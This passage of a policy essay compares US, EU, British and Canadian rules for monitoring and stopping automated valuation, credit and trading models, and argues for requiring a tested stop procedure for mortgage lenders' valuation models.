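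A company that buys homes can't copy this check because houses have no live market price, but it could more easily adopt the capital limit. The company that signs 100 contracts a week at $300,000 each normally has 1,800 houses owned or under contract, worth $540 million. A $600 million limit would leave room for 200 more. If resales stopped completely, the limit would halt buying after two weeks, before the company had found out what was wrong. But if the company overvalued houses by 3% and they kept selling at a loss, the limit wouldn't stop the buying.

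A kill switch also has no effect on executed trades. The EU rule covers only unexecuted orders, so a firm that has bought at bad prices still has to sell what it bought, just as an iBuyer still has to resell its houses.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act includes duties to monitor AI systems and to stop them. It treats AI systems as high-risk when they assess people's creditworthiness, or assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Its high-risk list does not include valuing houses or pricing home or car insurance.

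The company that supplies a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The company must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. A supplier that learns its system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

A lender or insurer that uses the system must also monitor it. If the firm has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes on them.

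This duty to suspend depends on the risk to people's rights, not on the lender's losses. Suppose a credit model drifts and underestimates defaults by two percentage points. The lender loses money, but its customers' rights are probably not at risk, so it can keep using the model. If the drift instead causes the model to refuse far more applicants from one ethnic group, the lender may have to suspend it even if the loans it still makes are profitable.

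The Act originally set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. It is unclear how much retraining would count as such a change, which matters for a lender that refits the same model every month.

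### Britain and Canada

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, is more specific than SR 26-2 about models that perform badly. Since May 2024 it has expected banks that use their own models to calculate capital to have procedures for poor performance, including adjusting a model's output and restricting its use. Someone independent should review the adjustments, which would be a useful check on ones like those alleged at Zillow. These are supervisory expectations, and each bank still sets its own thresholds.

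In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions finished its guideline on model risk, E-23, in September 2025. It takes effect on May 1, 2027 and covers AI and machine-learning models at federally regulated banks and insurers. The guideline applies from a model's design to its decommissioning, so an institution has to plan how it will retire a model as well as how it will monitor it. A planned retirement can take months, though, so it doesn't replace a way to stop the model's decisions the same day.

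### The rules applied to different decisions

The table applies these rules to some of the automated decisions discussed so far.

| Automated decision | Duty to monitor the model | Duty to be able to stop |
|---|---|---|
| iBuyer's cash offer, US | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Mortgage decision using an AVM, US | Random testing, no set frequency | None stated |
| Loan approval by a bank's conventional model, US | Non-binding guidance | None stated |
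| Loan approval by a bank's AI agent, US | Examiners may ask | Examiners may ask |
| Broker's share order, US | Regular review of controls | Systems must block orders over set limits |
| Algorithmic share order, EU | Real-time alerts | Kill switch and automatic limit on repeats |
| Credit score for a person, EU | Yes, under the AI Act's delayed duties | Stop procedure, and suspension if people are at risk |

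Duties in the US are weak, with a partial exception for banks' own trading models. Under the Basel rules, a bank can lose permission to use a model for calculating capital if losses exceed the model's forecast on too many days. Losing that permission doesn't necessarily stop the bank from trading on the model's prices.

### Should the law require a way to stop valuation models?

The best argument for a binding rule is that people other than the lender can bear the cost of a bad valuation. Suppose a homeowner refinances a house worth $400,000, and a drifted AVM values it at $420,000. A loan of 95% of that value is $399,000, which leaves the owner with $1,000 of equity. If the owner has to sell a year later at the same price and pays 6% in selling costs, the proceeds will be about $23,000 less than the original loan. The lender may have sold the loan by then, so it has less reason to stop using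 the AVM than if it had kept the risk. One commenter on the AVM rule warned that bad valuations could also misprice mortgage insurance and leave taxpayers with more of the risk.

A halt also causes fairly little disruption in mortgage lending because lenders can fall back on appraisals while the AVM is off. At $500 each, appraisals for a lender that makes 200 loans a day would cost $100,000 a day. Borrowers would wait a week or two longer, and some might lose a purchase, but most could still get their loans.

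The argument is much weaker for an iBuyer. Its shareholders bear most of the loss when it pays too much for a home, and the homeowner who sold to it gains. Zillow's investors lost money and sued over what the company had told them, and they didn't need a rule on valuation models to do so. A regulator that forced iBuyers to stop would mainly protect investors from a business risk they had chosen to take, and would do some harm to owners who wanted a quick sale.

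Another argument for leaving the choice to firms is that the right threshold for a halt varies from firm to firm. In the earlier example, even a single company could only narrow its own threshold to between 3% and 31%. A regulator choosing one level for every lender would know less than each lender does. A common threshold could also make lenders halt at the same time, cutting off credit just as prices were falling.

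These are good objections to a law that dictates when a firm must stop its model, but weak ones to a law that requires a working stop procedure. The EU's trading rule already requires firms to have a kill switch and, in most situations, lets them decide when to use it. A similar rule for mortgage lenders could require them to name someone with the authority to stop automated valuations, to test the procedure and the fallback once a year, and to record every use. A small lender that buys its valuations from a supplier could comply by checking that it can switch to appraisals the same day.

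Such a rule would have little effect on a lender whose managers refuse to use the switch. Requiring standard tests with results that supervisors can see would help more, and two commenters on the AVM rule came close to proposing this. If a lender had to report its AVM's average error every month, a supervisor could ask why the model was still approving loans when its valuations were 5% too high on average. Lenders would have to agree on how to calculate that error, and they would need appraisals to calculate it in states where sale prices are not public.
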